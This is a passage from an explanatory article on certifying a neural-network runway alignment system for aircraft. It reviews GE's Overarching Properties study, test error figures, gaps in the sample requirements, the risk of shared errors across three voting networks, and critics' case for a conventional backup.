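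A defeater is a reason to doubt the conclusion, and the applicant has to answer it. The parts of the argument, including its premises, conclusion and defeaters, follow the Friendly Argument Notation, a plain-text format that Holloway devised. The assessor has to judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises together support the conclusion, which takes more expertise than confirming that someone completed a task.

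### GE's runway alignment system

The July 2026 study for the FAA by Paul and colleagues at GE applies this approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway centerline from touchdown until it stops. The system might serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated. One version allows a human to override it, while the other involves no human. The researchers assume Level A for both.

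Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three perception subsystems. In each subsystem, an input filter is meant to block pictures unlike the training data, and a trained network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading relative to the runway. A flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The network is tiny, which makes it easier to analyze. Conventional software first crops and shrinks each picture, divides it into 128 boxes and keeps one brightness value per box, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. If the network's first layer only holds those 128 values, training sets just 2,290 numbers. But reducing the picture to 128 values discards information. Each box has 256 pixels, so a streak of glare covering a sixteenth of a box gives the same value as white paint filling it. An input filter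 that receives only the reduced picture cannot distinguish the two.

The data come from a public Stanford collection made with a flight simulator. It has 179,327 training pictures and 26,396 test pictures of one runway, taken by a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. The table shows the mean squared error on the test pictures.

| Test pictures | Network trained on that condition only | Network trained on all four |
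|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

The study uses the combined network, which was trained on all four conditions. Paul and colleagues take its results as a sign that it generalizes across conditions, but a better test would use a condition left out of training. The network trained only on mornings had an error of 103 at night, about 45 times its morning error. The combined network's results therefore provide little evidence of how it would perform in rain or snow, or on another runway.

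The error figures are also hard to relate to safety. They combine the squared errors in distance and heading, and the researchers give no units. Suppose that the night figure is a sum, that distance is in meters, and that all the error is in distance. The root-mean-square error is then √15.7, or about 4 meters. The aircraft in the earlier taxiing example had 13 meters to spare on each side. A mean square of 15.7 guarantees only that errors of 13 meters or more occur in at most

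15.7 / 13² ≈ 9 percent

of the pictures. The real share is probably far smaller, but a safety assessment needs evidence of how rare the large errors are, which an average cannot supply.

### From hazards to requirements

The hazard assessment follows the usual steps. Loss of steering and incorrect steering are both catastrophic, and so are the failures of the three perception subsystems that would cause them. The researchers list two failure conditions for the network itself, but say the list is not exhaustive. The network may give a wrong answer because of ordinary noise or distortion missing from the training data, or no answer because the filter has blocked an unfamiliar image.

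They then write four sample requirements.

| Applies to | Requirement, in short |
|---|---|
| Perception subsystem | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centerline and the runway's during approach and landing. |
| Network | Compute the same angle when it receives a filtered picture. |
| Training data | Include every known, non-malicious variation in the input that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. |
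| Flight management system | Announce a failure when the outputs of all three subsystems disagree for ten cycles in a row. |

The requirements have several gaps when compared with the concept of operation. The first two cover heading but not distance, so a network that ignored distance could satisfy both while the aircraft rolled parallel to the centerline with one wheel on the grass. They also set no tolerance for error in the angle, so no network could meet them if they were read strictly, and almost any network could if they were read loosely. They include the approach, although the concept starts at touchdown and the training pictures show an aircraft already on the runway. The third requirement constrains the data, which does not guarantee that a network trained on it is correct.

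The sample requirements therefore lack intent by the study's own definition. That would be a serious finding in a real project, but this is a research exercise. The researchers wanted an example difficult enough to improve their general arguments, and they chose this one partly because a network already existed and they could publish the results. They treat the quality of the training-data requirement as out of scope and call the three-way redundancy a "simple notional example".

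### When all three networks agree and are wrong

The fourth requirement is the main protection against a wrong answer from a network. Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the centerline and two distance estimates agree if they are within 1 meter of each other. The study does not define agreement, so this tolerance and the outputs below are invented.

| Estimated distances (m) | What happened | Does the system announce a failure? |
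|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 6.0 | One network is wrong | No, but the other two can outvote it |
| 0.1, 4.0, 8.0 | Two are wrong in different ways | Yes, after ten cycles |
| 0.1, 5.0, 5.2 | Two share an error | No, and a majority vote picks the wrong answer |
| 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | All three share an error | No |

In the last two cases, the aircraft steers away from the centerline without warning. Networks trained on the same data are likely to share some errors. A bright strip of repaired concrete could look like the centerline to all three, and the night results suggest darkness would make all of them less accurate at once. Different camera positions help with problems that affect one camera, such as a dirty lens. But the training pictures all came from the right wing, and Paul and colleagues do not describe data for the other two positions.

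The ten-cycle delay also matters. With ten pictures a second, an aircraft rolling at 35 m/s and pointed 5 degrees off the runway heading moves about 3 meters sideways before the announcement. With one picture a second, the rate in the training data, it would move about 30 meters and leave most runways before the announcement.

Even a prompt announcement only turns misleading data into a loss of data, which the hazard assessment also classes as catastrophic. In the version with a human pilot, the pilot could take over, but the fully automatic version needs another source of guidance. The researchers mention that the flight management system would combine the networks' results with other sensor information, but no sample requirement specifies how the system should steer after the networks disagree.

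### Why innocuity is hardest for a network

The study makes a general argument for each property. The argument for intent covers the requirements and the development data, which must suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no incorrect samples. It also requires that nobody use the network outside its intended scope. The argument for correctness covers the training process and the tests, which the team runs once on the trained network and again on the version in the target computer. The test data must be separate from the development data.

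For ordinary code, a team can support innocuity by finding the parts that serve no requirement and then removing them or showing that they are harmless. A network has no such parts to find, so Paul and colleagues look at behavior instead. They count anything the network does that could contribute to a failure of the larger system as a failure condition, even an occasional wrong answer that would be normal for a good network. The argument for innocuity then has two steps:

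1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the network and its filter.
2. A requirement mitigates each one, either in the network and filter or in a component downstream.

If both are true, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. The second step allows for downstream components because a network that misreads an ordinary picture has no other information that could reveal the mistake. In an earlier GE study of a Level D battery monitor, the researchers could establish innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Innocuity is much harder to show at Level A, where a wrong answer can be catastrophic.

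The first step is the weak one because, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, it is hard to prove that anyone has found every failure condition. The sample system does not satisfy the second step, since its downstream requirement leaves shared errors unmitigated. The input filter, which is supposed to keep the network within its scope, is another gap because the researchers' open questions include how to define an abnormal picture and how to test whether data are representative.

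### A hybrid plan

Paul and colleagues propose using the Overarching Properties only for the network and its filter. The camera software, flight management system and autopilot could stay under DO-178C, with DO-254 for hardware and the ARP4754 series for the system. This seems sensible because those standards already work for conventional parts and authorities know how to apply them.

The boundary between the two needs care. The software that shrinks the pictures must treat them identically in training, testing and flight, or the test results no longer apply. DO-178C covers both this software and the check on the three outputs. For innocuity, the applicant only has to show that adequate downstream requirements exist, and the downstream team shows that its software meets them. If each team assumes that the other has dealt with shared errors, both can finish their work without addressing them.

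Daw and colleagues had worked out how such a plan might fit into a certification project, using a drone's onboard model of its own motion as the example. The applicant submits a planned argument with its certification plan. The authority responds with rebuttals, and the two sides revise the argument until they agree. The applicant tracks later changes, then submits the final argument with its evidence. Early review helps because a missing premise takes much less work to fix before the team has collected its data.

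### The case for trusting the network less

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same three properties to describe how engineers assure conventional software. They disagree with GE's approach because they doubt anyone can show that a network has these properties. In their view, strong assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a trained network, so they prefer to guard the network with simpler systems.

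Their reasoning about tests in the 2025 version of their report shows why understanding the network matters so much. Littlewood and Strigini found that n failure-free hours alone give only even odds of another n. If engineers already have good reason to be 95 percent confident that the program has no faults, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours after the same test. A new fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year then needs about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, which is feasible, and its service record can support confidence in later years. Without an understanding of the network, engineers cannot justify the initial 95 percent confidence, and the tests provide much weaker evidence of safety.

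They are equally skeptical about voting. Like Littlewood and Strigini, they think a hard input may make several diverse components fail at once, and they see no feasible way to validate that the components fail independently. They rate a design as only "weakly assured" if it combines several perception systems into a single picture of the surroundings. Adding a conventional, non-AI backup makes the overall design assurable.

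For runway alignment, that backup could compare an accurate satellite position with a surveyed centerline. It would catch an error that all three networks shared and provide guidance after the networks disagreed. GE's argument for innocuity already permits such a backup because it allows downstream mitigation. Bloomfield and Rushby's position is therefore a good guide to writing the downstream requirement, at least where a conventional sensor is adequate, though they admit that simple guards may intervene too often or too crudely.

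### Bias and uneven review

An applicant arguing that its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A fixed list of objectives offers some protection against this bias, because the team must do work that it might prefer to skip. A persuasive argument can also lead a reviewer to overlook an unstated assumption, such as that the three networks will not make the same mistake.

Defeaters are the main reply to concerns about bias. Lynx, a software vendor, describes them as a way to remove it by recording counterarguments and how the applicant dealt with them. They should help, since a reviewer can see which doubts the team considered. But the team that wrote the argument usually chooses the defeaters too, and may choose ones it can answer. Rebuttals from the authority, or from a separate team paid to find flaws, would be a stronger check.

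Supporters of the approach also worry about uneven review. Daw and colleagues warn that if companies submit arguments in any format they like, authorities will struggle to interpret them and will decide inconsistently. They suggest a structured notation and a library of approved argument patterns, and they would use the properties only where existing standards fit badly. Approved patterns would make reviews more consistent, though a company could fill one in as mechanically as a checklist. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) adds a method for assessing arguments. Wasson and Holloway also call for training. They see a written argument as a basis for negotiation, which gives both sides something definite to discuss but does not guarantee that their conclusion is true.

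Another complaint, made in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), is that the properties are too abstract to use as a complete means of compliance without refinement. Daw and Holloway reply with more than a dozen case studies, including a drone geofence, code generators and several networks. One case study, of a detection system called ADIMA, exposed problems in specifying the operational design domain.

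The case studies show that engineers can build such arguments and learn from them. They are weaker evidence that authorities can rely on the arguments, because supporters of the approach wrote many of the studies and Daw and Holloway do not report an approval based on any of them. Holloway wrote in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether evaluation by argument would work in practice. A useful next test would be to give several assessors the same argument, with a few deliberate flaws, and compare what they find.
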